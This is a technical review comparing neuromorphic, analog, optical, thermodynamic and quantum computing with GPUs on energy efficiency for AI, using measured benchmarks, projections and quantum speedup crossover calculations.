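J. Brad Aimone, who studies neuromorphic algorithms at Sandia, reported in a talk that neuromorphic chips excel at sampling problems, which involve estimating an answer from many random trials (summarised in *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare*, 2026). The trials are largely independent, so many small cores can run them while exchanging few messages. Training and running large neural networks require far more communication.

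### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a shared scale, so for each input the chip needs only to add, subtract or skip. The model keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a key-value cache that grows with the text. Its units send 16-bit numbers, so it is not strictly a spiking network.

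The main comparison was with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU system for robots and similar devices, which ran two conventional language models of similar size. The table shows the Jetson's best results over a range of text lengths.

| | Loihi 2, 370 million weights | Jetson, Qwen, 500 million | Jetson, Llama-style, 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
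| Writing, millijoules per token | 405 | 785 | 719 |
| Reading, tokens per second | 6,632 | 3,861 | 3,153 |
| Reading, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Average score on six language tests | 39.8% | 51.1% | Not tested |

Loihi 2 generated text about 2.7 times as fast as Qwen and used a little over half as much energy per token. It processed prompts 1.7 times as fast and used 16% less energy at the prompt lengths that suit Qwen best. Abreu and colleagues report larger gains for prompt processing, about twofold in both speed and energy, but these don't hold at those lengths.

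Guessing would score about 33% on these multiple-choice tests, and Qwen beat that by nearly three times as much as the Loihi 2 model did. Abreu and colleagues think better training would close much of this gap. They measured accuracy by simulating the compressed model on a GPU. They did not score the Llama-style model because it was trained on Italian.

Other details of the comparison favour Loihi 2. The Jetson's models used 16-bit weights, and shorter weights would have reduced the data it had to fetch. The Jetson also handled one request at a time, which is realistic for a robot but not for a data centre. The Loihi 2 system left out the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which would take about seven more chips.

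Loihi 2 used about 1/24 as much energy per generated token as an H100 running the same model. This is a very weak test of the H100, which produced only 13.5 tokens a second. The model's weights occupy 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 can read that much from memory about 4,500 times a second, so it ran at 0.3% of the speed its memory would allow. Most of the energy the H100 used went to keeping it on while it was largely idle.

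The result also shows that projections can be far off. From tests on one chip, Abreu and colleagues had estimated that writing would take 59 millijoules per token, about a seventh of the 405 millijoules they measured on 24 chips. They expect further work to bring the measured figure close to the estimate. Xu and colleagues cite a related paper that claims up to 10 times less energy and four times the speed of small GPUs, but the August 2026 study by Richter and colleagues still used the measured 405 millijoules as its starting point.

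### Adding more silence

Richter and colleagues estimated how much more the same model could gain if more of its units were inactive. They gave each group of inputs a threshold below which every value becomes zero, and continued training the model with a penalty for non-zero values. The model learned the thresholds and how to work with fewer active units. The sparsest version could skip 80% of its additions.

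Their formula for the gain in writing speed is

gain = 1/*r* × 1/(0.8 + 0.2*ρ*)

where *r* is the share of additions that remain and *ρ* is the share of messages that remain. The second factor reflects an assumption that messages between chips account for 20% of the time. With *r* at 0.20 and *ρ* at 0.67, the gain is 5.4-fold, which would raise writing speed from 41.5 to 224 tokens a second and reduce the energy to 75 millijoules per token. Nearly all of this gain comes from skipping arithmetic.

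Richter and colleagues did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2, and the earlier estimate was off by a factor of seven, so the projection needs a measurement to confirm it. The model's average accuracy on four tests also fell from 41.9% to 39.7%, a loss of about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

Their headline gains over the Jetson, 37 times the speed and one-sixteenth of the energy, are for reading a 500-token prompt, a length at which the small GPU is least efficient. At 8,000 tokens, the same projection gives about six times Qwen's speed and a quarter of its energy use.

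A spiking model can easily perform worse than a conventional one on hardware that doesn't suit it. On average, 90% of the spike values that Liu sampled at the input stage of SymbolicLight V1 were zero, but the software did the arithmetic for the zeros anyway. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU, the 194-million-weight model generated 22.8 tokens a second, compared with 91.5 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. By a rough estimate, it used three times as much energy per token. It also predicted text slightly less well, with 7.7% higher perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next token). The speed gap is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a neuromorphic chip, but it shows that researchers who develop spiking models on GPUs are at a disadvantage until suitable hardware is available.

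### Two smaller tasks

The largest claimed energy saving is on a much simpler problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained a program to do this in *All On-Board*, running both the learning and the simulated cart on one Loihi 2 chip. They report more than 1,000 times the energy efficiency of a laptop processor.

This ratio covers only dynamic energy, the extra energy a chip uses when it is working. Keeping the board switched on took 1.78 of Loihi 2's 1.80 watts. Counting all the power used, each learning step took 105 microjoules on Loihi 2 and 7,024 on the laptop processor, a 67-fold difference. At best, 36% of the programs produced on Loihi 2 could do the task, compared with 62% on the laptop. If both trained for the same number of steps at those success rates, Loihi 2 would use about 39 times less energy per successful program.

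The laptop was also a weak baseline. The program learns a table of only 144 numbers, and each update should take at most a few hundred basic operations, but it took the laptop's processor about 163 microseconds, or some 360,000 clock cycles. Most of that time presumably went on software overhead, and a small conventional controller running efficient code might have closed much of the gap.

*Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (Banerjee, Rounak and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for a network of 500 spiking neurons that detects drops in laser power in a metal 3D printer. The estimated energy per result was 0.6 microjoules on a GPU, 0.82 on the original Loihi, 17.2 on a CPU and about 22 on SpiNNaker2. These estimates were calculated from published figures for energy use per operation. They probably understate the GPU's energy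 use, because such a small network would leave most of the GPU idle.

The spiking network was also less accurate than a moving average, which any cheap processor can calculate. On an F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the network reached 0.79 with the best sensor, while the moving average scored 0.84.

Katti and colleagues expect the first uses of neuromorphic chips to be in small devices with sensors, such as robots and drones. These devices have little power, respond to one input at a time, and often have nothing to process. Data centres try to keep their chips busy, which leaves less idle time to exploit.

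### Why training is harder

The standard training calculation fails with spiking units. A spiking unit either fires or stays silent, so a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to its output. When the change does matter, the output jumps between 0 and 1. The calculation therefore gives no useful indication of which way to shift the weights.

The usual remedy, called a surrogate gradient, runs the network with real spikes but treats the jump as a smooth slope during training. Liu uses the formula 1/(1 + 4*a*²) for the slope, where *a* is the distance between the unit's stored value and its threshold. The slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.5 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.2 at a distance of 1, so units close to firing influence training most. The method works, but the slopes are wrong, and errors can build up over many layers and time steps.

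A further obstacle is that a unit's stored value depends on what happened at every earlier step, so the computer has to do at least part of the calculation in order. Conventional language models can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs far better.

Researchers can avoid most of this by training a conventional network and then converting its values to spikes. Xu and colleagues did so with models of 7 to 14 billion weights and report up to 13 times less energy use than a conventional 4-bit version, at similar accuracy. But conversion doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the original network. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 can adjust weights on the chip, though Katti and colleagues note that most neuromorphic chips only run networks trained on other hardware. For now, any gain from these chips would apply mainly to inference.

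There is very little evidence about large models. The largest model that Liu trained with spikes from the start had 0.8 billion weights and was trained on 48.8 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP used in the large training run discussed earlier. The model measured on Loihi 2 is even smaller.

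The only comparison across model sizes is mildly discouraging. Richter and colleagues applied the same penalty to versions of their model with 370 million and 2.7 billion weights. The smaller version could skip 70% of additions and lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, while the larger could skip 63% and lost about 2.1 points. Two models are far too few to establish a trend.

Memory would be a problem for large models even if training were easy. The complete 370-million-weight model would need about 31 Loihi 2 chips, with roughly 12 million weights on each. At that density, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 134,000 chips, the number in 116 Hala Points, but they fit on eight Nvidia B200s. A newer neuromorphic chip would hold more weights but would still be short of on-chip space, as Groq's chips are. Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic hardware is not yet ready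 for production use with the largest models.

### The gain in years of progress

In the fairest measured comparison for AI, Loihi 2 used 1.8 times less energy than the Jetson to generate text with models of about 400 million weights. The table converts this and two larger claims into years of progress, first at the recent 34% annual improvement in energy efficiency, and then at the faster pace of Koomey's law, under which efficiency doubled every 1.57 years.

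| Comparison | Energy gain | Years at 34% a year | Years under Koomey's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text, Loihi 2 and Jetson, measured | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Writing text with sparser activity, projected | 9.6 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Balancing a pole, whole board and laptop processor | 67 | 14 | 9.5 |

Even two years is an overestimate, because the Jetson was already about two years old when Abreu and colleagues ran their tests in January 2025. Two years of growth at 34% a year would bring a 1.8-fold gain anyway, so AI Impacts' method gives a discontinuity of about zero. Loihi 2 was older than the Jetson, however, so a current neuromorphic chip might do better.

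Only the pole-balancing result passes the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, which is ten years of progress, and it does so at the 34% rate and in comparison with a poorly matched alternative. The projected gain from sparser activity would be important if it held up, but it amounts to less than ten years of progress at either rate.

Nobody can convert these gains into price-performance, because Intel lends Loihi 2 to researchers and does not publish a price. The 24 chips in the language-model test together contain 744 square millimetres of silicon, almost as much as one H100, but the H100 can hold a model about a hundred times as large.

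## Analog in-memory and optical computing

Loihi 2 stores weights beside the circuits that use them but still adds them up digitally. In an analog in-memory chip, the component that stores a weight also multiplies the input by it. Optical processors do the same arithmetic with light.

### Multiplying with resistors

The usual analog design is a grid of wires, with one row for each input, one column for each output, and an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor's conductance, or how easily current flows through it, represents a weight. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor multiplies an input by a weight. The currents entering a column then add up, according to Kirchhoff's current law.

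Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, which the chip applies as 0.2 and 0.3 volts. One output has weights of 0.5 and 1, and the other has 2 and 0.5. If 10 microsiemens of conductance stands for a weight of 1, then 1 microamp of current stands for 1 in the result.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0.2 V | 5 μS gives 1 μA | 20 μS gives 4 μA |
| Row 2, 0.3 V | 10 μS gives 3 μA | 5 μS gives 1.5 μA |
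| Total current | 4 μA | 5.5 μA |

The correct answers are 4 and 5.5. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers give each output two columns and subtract one current from the other.

A grid with *n* rows and *n* columns does *n*² multiplications in one step, however large *n* is, but it also needs *n*² resistors, so the total resources grow just as fast as before. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar result for analog machines that solve differential equations. Running time is a poor measure of effort for these machines, because an engineer can always shorten it by rescaling time in the equations. A better measure is the length of the path that the machine's changing quantities trace out. Analog machines with paths of polynomial length can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time. Any gain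 from analog hardware should therefore come from using fewer resources per operation.

### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical method multiplies by sending light, with brightness proportional to the input, through a modulator that passes a set fraction of it. For example, light of brightness 3 comes out of a modulator set to 0.5 with brightness 1.5. A light detector then adds the contributions from several beams. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that works this way, with nine inputs and three outputs. The chip gives each input a different wavelength so that the beams add without interfering.

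Other designs rely on interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one part and recombines them. The delay sets the weight by controlling how much of the light reaches a chosen output. With no delay, all of it does. With a delay of a quarter of a wavelength, 50% does, and with a delay of half a wavelength, none does. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by a whole matrix, but a general *n*-by-*n* matrix needs about *n*² adjustable delays.

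Designers can also represent weights with tiny rings that each filter one wavelength, or with materials whose light absorption depends on their crystal structure. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments in which rings held weights with 7 to 9 bits of precision and the absorbing materials held them with 4 to 6.

### From digital to analog and back

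Converters have to turn each digital input into a voltage or a brightness before the grid can process it, and other converters turn each result back into digits. In Meyer and colleagues' prototype, the converters and amplifiers use most of the energy. They project that the chip would use 2.5 watts in continuous operation, which works out to 0.022 trillion operations per joule. Their figure for Nvidia's H200 is 5.65 trillion, about 260 times higher.

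A larger grid would use less energy per multiplication, because the number of multiplications grows with *n*² and the number of converters only with *n*. At the prototype's power per input or output, an optical grid would have to be about 1,200 by 1,200 to match the H200. Meyer and colleagues cite 32 by 32 as the largest size demonstrated for a grid of this type.

More precise conversion takes more time and energy. A single measurement on the prototype has an error of about 19%, and averaging four measurements reduces it to 11%. Halving random error takes four times as many measurements, so each extra bit of precision multiplies the time and energy needed by roughly four. Averaging stops helping at an error of about 3%, most of which comes from imperfectly set weights.

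*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an electronic chip from IBM and Micron that stores weights in flash memory. The chip applies each 8-bit input as a series of pulses, each worth half as much as the one before. A converter on each column counts how many times the current fills a small capacitor. Charge left over at the end of a pulse would normally be lost, and carrying it over to the next pulse noticeably reduced the error. An exact sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights could need 21 bits. The chip's results are about as accurate as digital arithmetic with 3-bit weights.

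Analog weights can also drift, as they do in the Peking University chip, and optical parts are sensitive to temperature. The optical computing company Lightmatter says in *A New Kind of Computer* that it had to stabilise each of about a million optical components with its own control circuits.

Rewriting the weights also takes time. Meyer and colleagues' chip holds only 27 weights at a time and takes 62 milliseconds to replace them, mainly because its control electronics are slow. Their larger test network has about 212,000 weights, so loading each one once would take at least eight minutes. Faster electronics would shorten this, but Patel and Singh point out that no practical optical memory exists, so an optical processor has to fetch its weights from electronic memory, just as a GPU does.

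A flash grid can hold a whole network and leave its weights in place. It suits inference much better than training, because flash is slow to write and wears out. Some of the work stays digital, including the simple function applied after each layer. The key-value cache is a poor fit for a fixed grid, because its contents keep changing.

### How much energy the whole system can save

If new hardware makes a share *s* of a system's energy use *k* times cheaper, the gain for the whole system is

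gain = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose arithmetic uses 30% of a system's energy, and new hardware cuts that energy by a factor of a thousand. The overall efficiency gain is 1 / (0.7 + 0.0003), or about 1.4, which equals 1.2 years of progress at 34% a year. Eliminating the remaining arithmetic energy would barely change this. A 19-fold gain, enough for a ten-year discontinuity, would require eliminating about 95% of the system's energy use.

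The share of a chip's power that goes to arithmetic depends on the workload. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses measured values for the H100 of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from main memory. At full speed, arithmetic would therefore use about 515 of the chip's 700 watts, or 74%. If a training run reached 40% of full speed and the chip still drew close to 700 watts, the share would be about 29%. Arithmetic would account for an even smaller share of the whole server's energy, since GPUs typically use a little over 60% of that energy during inference (*TokenPowerBench*, 2025).

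Arithmetic accounts for a much smaller share of the energy when a model generates text. The table applies the same values to Llama 3 8B with 16-bit weights. The last column assumes that the weights stay in an analog grid as efficient as the IBM–Micron chip and that the cache stays in ordinary memory. The estimates exclude idle power and data movement within the chip.

| Users served together, and length of text | Arithmetic's share of energy | Gain if arithmetic were free | Gain if weights also stayed in the grid |
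|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 4,096 tokens | 0.5% | 1.01 | 29 |
| 1 user, 128,000 tokens | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 100 users, 4,096 tokens | 11% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 users, 128,000 tokens | 0.5% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A share of 30% is therefore plausible for training but high for generating text. The only large gain in the table comes from not fetching the weights, and it disappears when many users share each fetch or when the text is long.

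GPUs waste some arithmetic, so the true shares are higher for small groups of users. A GPU's matrix unit works on blocks of fixed size and fills unused places with zeros. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that this padding multiplied the number of operations by up to 64 on an A100 and, with the data movement it caused, took up to 20.5% of the energy used beyond idle power. Eliminating all of this waste would give a gain of about 1.3 times.

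The formula also assumes that operators keep using the system in the same way. Karfakis and colleagues modelled a cluster of 144 GPUs serving DeepSeek-V3 and doubled the speed of its matrix arithmetic. Energy per token fell by at most 6% when nothing else changed, but by 31% when they also divided the work better, mainly because faster chips could serve more users together. Faster arithmetic can therefore help more than the formula suggests, but these results are modelled, and the 1.4-fold gain equals little more than a year of progress.

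### The strongest demonstrations

Lightmatter's processor, described in *Nature* in April 2025, ran the image-recognition network ResNet and the language model BERT. The company says their accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. To achieve this, the processor gave each block of numbers its own scale, as Nvidia does for 4-bit numbers, and amplified weak signals before converting them. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* adds that the processor generated text with NanoGPT, a very small language model.

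Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That power figure appears to include the converters, which are in the same package, but not the two conventional processors in each server. Physics World reports that the processor has four optical grids of 128 by 128. The package contains 50 billion transistors, more than half as many as an H100, but its 16-bit speed is about a fifteenth of the H100's peak. Lightmatter didn't compare the processor with a particular GPU in its announcement.

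The IBM–Micron chip ran WideResNet, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten types of object, the network scored 95.96% on the chip and 96.39% in software. The gap was wider with a hundred types of object, where it scored 76.57% on the chip and 79.8% in software. The chip did all the matrix multiplications, and ordinary software did the rest. Power measurements on the working chip gave an efficiency of 4.2 trillion operations per joule, but this figure covers only the matrix multiplications. Narayanan and colleagues compare it with other in-memory chips, not with a GPU.

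The next table compares these results with those for conventional chips and for HERMES, an earlier analog chip from IBM that Katti and colleagues describe. The figures are for different levels of precision, and those for in-memory chips cover less of the system.

| Chip | How it multiplies | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues' prototype (projected) | Light | 0.022 |
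| Lightmatter | Light | 0.82 |
| H100, 16-bit | Digital | 1.4 |
| HERMES, high and low precision | Analog | 2.5 and 9.8 |
| IBM–Micron | Analog | 4.2 |
| H100, 8-bit, skipping some zeros | Digital | 5.65 |
| Experimental in-memory chip, 2026 | Digital | 63 |

In Narayanan and colleagues' own comparison, a digital chip has the best efficiency figure. The chip does its arithmetic inside the same kind of fast memory that processors already use, though the figure leaves out the energy needed to reload weights. A large gain in efficiency evidently does not require analog arithmetic.

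The flash chip's main advantage is its density. It holds about 5 million weights per square millimetre, 36 times as many as the digital chip and 12 times as many as the densest earlier analog chip in the comparison. Storing Llama 3 8B's weights at that density would take about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, the area of about two H100 chips, compared with about 70 at the digital chip's density.

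Some optical results look much more dramatic because they measure delay. Sun, Zhu and Azaña (2026), in *Programmable photonic neural engine with all-optical nonlinear activation and 40,000 connections*, claim delays more than 100 times shorter than those of the best electronic processors. However, their largest network has 40,000 connections, while a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1 million.

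### Optical links

Optical links use light to carry data between chips, which then compute electronically. They avoid most of the problems above because they don't store weights or do precise analog sums. Lightmatter, which also sees data movement as a limit on efficiency, now concentrates on links. Patel and Singh report that its Passage M1000 carries 114 trillion bits a second in total, about four times the memory bandwidth of an H100. They find the same shift towards links across the industry.

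Links that use less energy could make it practical to keep more memory outside the chip package. Karfakis and colleagues estimate that the memory packaged with an A100 uses 13.1 picojoules per bit, while a much larger pool of separate memory uses 24.0, of which 10.5 goes to links and switches. Optical links that used no energy would reduce the 24.0 to 13.5. A GPU could then reach 640 gigabytes of memory for about the same energy per bit as the A100's original 40 gigabytes. This would be very useful for long key-value caches, but it is a 1.8-fold energy improvement for only one type of memory access, equal to about two years of progress.

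### Thermodynamic and reversible computing

Thermodynamic computing uses the natural random motion in a circuit to draw random samples. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress this noise, then uses more to calculate random-looking numbers. In a thermodynamic chip, each unit flips between 0 and 1 by itself, and its neighbours affect the share of time it spends at each value. Together, the values of many connected units form a sample from a chosen probability distribution.

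The start-up Normal Computing has built a circuit board with eight connected cells and used it to draw samples and invert small matrices. Another start-up, Extropic, claimed in 2025 that its design could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. A gain that large would equal 31 years of progress at 34% a year, but Extropic estimated it by simulating a larger chip than it had built. The task is also tiny by current standards, and the method needs models designed around sampling.

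Reversible chips recover energy by moving charge on and off their wires gradually and returning most of it to the power supply. A chip that takes twice as long over each step loses roughly half as much energy, but it needs more silicon to match a conventional chip's speed. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported recovering about half the energy in a simple test circuit. That is roughly a twofold saving, equivalent to a little over two years of progress in energy efficiency, but it doesn't apply to a complete processor.

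### Which could be ten years ahead

Optical arithmetic is very unlikely to produce a ten-year discontinuity in the energy efficiency of large AI systems. The best working optical processor is less efficient than an H100, and even arithmetic that used no energy would save too little. Optical links are more useful, but their effect looks like part of the ordinary trend.

In-memory computing has a better chance of causing an abrupt jump in devices that serve one user with short texts, where the estimated gain was 29-fold. That equals 11.5 years of progress, or about 7.5 after subtracting the four years between the H100 and the flash chip. Idle power would probably reduce the gain further, and digital in-memory chips could achieve a similar gain if they had room for the weights. Thermodynamic and reversible computing could in principle provide gains equal to more than ten years of progress, but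 so far the only support for this comes from simulations and small circuits.

Price-performance is harder to improve because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip. Flash memory could help because it is cheap and memory now accounts for most of the component cost. In the IBM–Micron chip, the flash cells take up about a twentieth of the area that Narayanan and colleagues count, and the researchers expect to shrink the surrounding circuits considerably. If the circuits became as compact as the cells, Llama 3 8B would fit in about 80 square millimetres, a tenth of the area of an H100. That could greatly lower the cost of running a fixed model, but the largest network in the chip's published tests is about 700 times smaller than Llama 3 8B.

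## Which problems quantum computers speed up, and by how much

Neuromorphic, analog and optical devices are meant to make each operation more efficient. An operation on a quantum computer is far slower and more expensive than one on an ordinary chip, so a quantum computer is worth using only for problems it can solve in far fewer steps. The gain therefore depends almost entirely on the problem.

### Amplitudes and interference

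A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Measuring it gives either 0 or 1. Before measurement, it can be in a superposition, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of the corresponding result, so amplitudes of 0.6 and −0.8 give a 36% chance of 0 and a 64% chance of 1. Measurement destroys the superposition and leaves only the result.

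Quantum computers get their power from the fact that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. Shor gives an example in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*. One common operation turns a 0 into amplitudes of 0.71 and 0.71, and a 1 into amplitudes of 0.71 and −0.71. Suppose a qubit starts with amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and −0.71 for 1. After the operation, the two contributions to 0 are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two contributions to 1 are both 0.5, which reinforce each other. This effect is called interference, and it means the qubit will now always give 1 when measured. If both amplitudes had started at 0.71, the qubit would always give 0, although measuring it before the operation could not have distinguished the two cases.

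A group of *n* qubits has an amplitude for each of its 2ⁿ combinations of 0s and 1s, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the visible universe. A measurement returns only one combination, which is why it is misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, considered a program that puts all 2ⁿ candidate answers into an equal superposition, checks each one, and then measures. Its chance of finding the right answer is 1 in 2ⁿ, the same as for a single guess. To do better, a program has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

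### Grover's search

*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, published by Lov Grover in 1996, describes a method for searching an unsorted list. An ordinary computer has to check half of the *N* entries to have an even chance of finding the right one. Grover's method needs only about √*N* look-ups.

The program starts with equal amplitudes for all entries. In each round, a look-up reverses the sign of the target's amplitude, and the program then replaces every amplitude with twice the average minus its old value. With four entries, the amplitudes start at 0.5. The look-up changes the target's to −0.5, which makes the average 0.25. The replacement then brings the target's amplitude to 1 and the others to 0, so one look-up is enough. With a million entries, the target's amplitude starts at 0.001, grows to about 0.003 and then 0.005, and gets close to 1 after about 785 look-ups.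 An ordinary computer would need 500,000 look-ups for an even chance of finding the target.

No quantum method can search an unstructured list much faster than Grover's algorithm. Bennett and colleagues proved this by comparing two runs of the same program, one on a list that contains the target and one on a list that doesn't. The program can succeed only if the two runs end in clearly different states. Each look-up adds to the difference only through the amplitude on the target, which must be small at first because the program does not know where the target is. A look-up can therefore push the two states apart by only about 2/√*N*, so the program needs a number of look-ups proportional to √*N*. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* later showed that Grover's count of about 0.79√*N* look-ups is the lowest possible.

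Zalka also proved that quantum search gains less from extra machines than ordinary search does. A hundred ordinary computers can divide up a list and search it a hundred times as fast as a single one could, but a hundred quantum computers can search it only ten times as fast as a single quantum computer could.

These proofs apply to problems with no structure to exploit. Bennett and colleagues stress that the proofs do not rule out a fast quantum method for NP-complete problems, though such a method would have to use something specific about the problem.

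### Shor's algorithm

Widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern.

To factor 33, for example, a program can pick another number, such as 5, and repeatedly multiply by it, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. This gives 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then the same ten numbers again, so the period is 10. The number halfway through is 23. Of the numbers on either side of it, 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3. (Some starting choices fail, for instance if the period is odd, and the program then tries another.) For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which can be astronomically long.

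A quantum computer puts one group of qubits into a superposition of many positions in the sequence and calculates the matching remainders in a second group. The program then applies a Fourier transform, an operation that picks out regular repetition, and nearly all the amplitudes that do not fit the period cancel. Without this step, a measurement would give only one random position and its remainder, which don't reveal the period. In Shor's illustration with 256 positions and a period of 10, the measured value after the transform is probably close to a multiple of 25.6, which is 256 divided by 10. If the result is 77, dividing it by 256 gives about 0.301. The nearest simple fraction is 3/10, and its denominator is the period. Some results give only part of the period, so the program may have to run several times.

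The best conventional factoring method that Shor compares with his quantum algorithm is the number field sieve. Doubling the length of the number from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the sieve's work by about a billion, using the usual value for the constant in its formula. By Shor's formula, the same doubling increases the number of quantum steps less than fivefold.

### Simulating molecules and materials

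Quantum computers should also be good at simulating other quantum systems, the use that the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in the early 1980s. An exact description of 50 interacting particles with two states each needs about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, or some 18 million gigabytes of memory. Each further particle doubles the memory needed, but a quantum computer needs only one more qubit to represent it. The quantum computer simulates the forces between the particles in many small steps, after which the user measures a property such as energy. Chemists could use the results to study catalysts, battery materials and other substances whose electrons interact strongly.

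*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that finding the lowest-energy state of a system such as a molecule is believed to be hard in general, even for quantum computers. They can efficiently cool a system to a local minimum, a state whose energy small changes cannot lower. Finding such a state is provably hard for ordinary computers if quantum computers are any more powerful than they are. Chemists also have approximate methods that work well for many molecules on ordinary computers, so the practical gain is smaller than the number of amplitudes suggests.

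### Which gains are proved

A quantum speedup is polynomial if a problem that takes *M* steps on a quantum computer takes some fixed power of *M*, such as *M*², on an ordinary computer. People loosely call any larger speedup exponential.

| Problem | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured search | Polynomial (*M*²) | Proved, counting look-ups |
| Factoring | Exponential, in the loose sense | No known fast conventional method |
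| Simulating how quantum systems change | Exponential | No known fast conventional method that works in general |
| Lowest-energy states | Varies | Probably hard for both in the worst case |

The largest gains are therefore the least certain in theory. Grover notes in *Quantum Mechanics helps in searching for a needle in a haystack* that the search gain, although only polynomial, does not depend on the unproved difficulty of factoring. The two exponential gains, in factoring and in simulating quantum systems, are linked. Shor notes that a fast conventional method for simulating any quantum system could also simulate a quantum computer running the factoring program. Decades of failure to find a fast conventional way to factor are therefore also evidence that no such simulation method exists.

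### When a square-root gain pays off

Many proposed uses in optimisation, finance and statistics rely on square-root gains like Grover's. Let *t*_q be the time for one quantum step and *t*_c the time for one conventional step. If the quantum computer needs *M* steps and its rival needs *M*², then

quantum time = *M* × *t*_q

conventional time = *M*² × *t*_c

The two are equal when *M* = *t*_q / *t*_c, which gives

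crossover time = *t*_q² / *t*_c

The crossover time is the running time beyond which the quantum computer finishes first. If a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and an ordinary chip does 10¹⁰ steps a second, the crossover time is 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. But the ordinary computer's work usually divides easily among many chips, and against 10,000 of them the crossover time is about three years.

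Even then, the quantum computer only matches the conventional chips. Its speed advantage grows in proportion to the running time, so being 54 times faster (equivalent to ten years of progress at 49% a year) would take a run 54 times as long. That is about six days against one chip and 170 years against 10,000. If conventional chips keep improving by 49% a year, quantum steps must get 22% faster each year to keep the crossover time from growing.

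Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, made the same calculation using estimates for actual hardware. A basic logic operation would take about 170 microseconds on the quantum computer they considered, mostly because of error correction, while an ordinary processor does one in less than a nanosecond. For a step with only 100 such operations, the crossover time was 2.4 hours against one processor core and 100 days against a thousand. For simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, on a problem with 512 variables, it was 320 days against one core and 880 years against a thousand.

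Larger polynomial gains change the result dramatically. If the conventional computer needs *M*ᵈ steps, the formula becomes

crossover time = *t*_q × (*t*_q / *t*_c)^(1/(*d* − 1))

| Conventional steps | Crossover against one chip | Crossover against 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| *M*² | 2.8 hours | 3.2 years |
| *M*³ | 3.2 seconds | 5.3 minutes |
| *M*⁴ | 0.2 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

The table uses the same step times as before. It leaves out all quantum overheads except slow steps, so it favors the quantum computer.

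### The analysis by Hoefler, Häner and Troyer

The best-known analysis of this kind is *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023). It compares a quantum computer that may exist in the coming decades with a single conventional chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100 but circuits specialised for the task. The quantum computer has 10,000 error-corrected qubits, can work on all of them at once, and takes 10 microseconds per operation. The conventional chip could do 550 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second, and the quantum computer 10,500.

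They then asked how much work each step could involve if the crossover had to come within a million seconds, or about 12 days. A step is one evaluation of the function that defines the problem, such as checking one candidate answer.

| Operations allowed per step | *M*² gain | *M*³ gain | *M*⁴ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplications | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit integer operations | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
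| Logical operations on single bits | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

With a square-root gain, there isn't time for even one multiplication per step. By these figures, the crossover time is about two months if each step has a single 16-bit multiplication, and about ten years if it has a single 32-bit integer operation. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that square-root gains are not enough and that useful applications will need at least an *M*³ or *M*⁴ gain.

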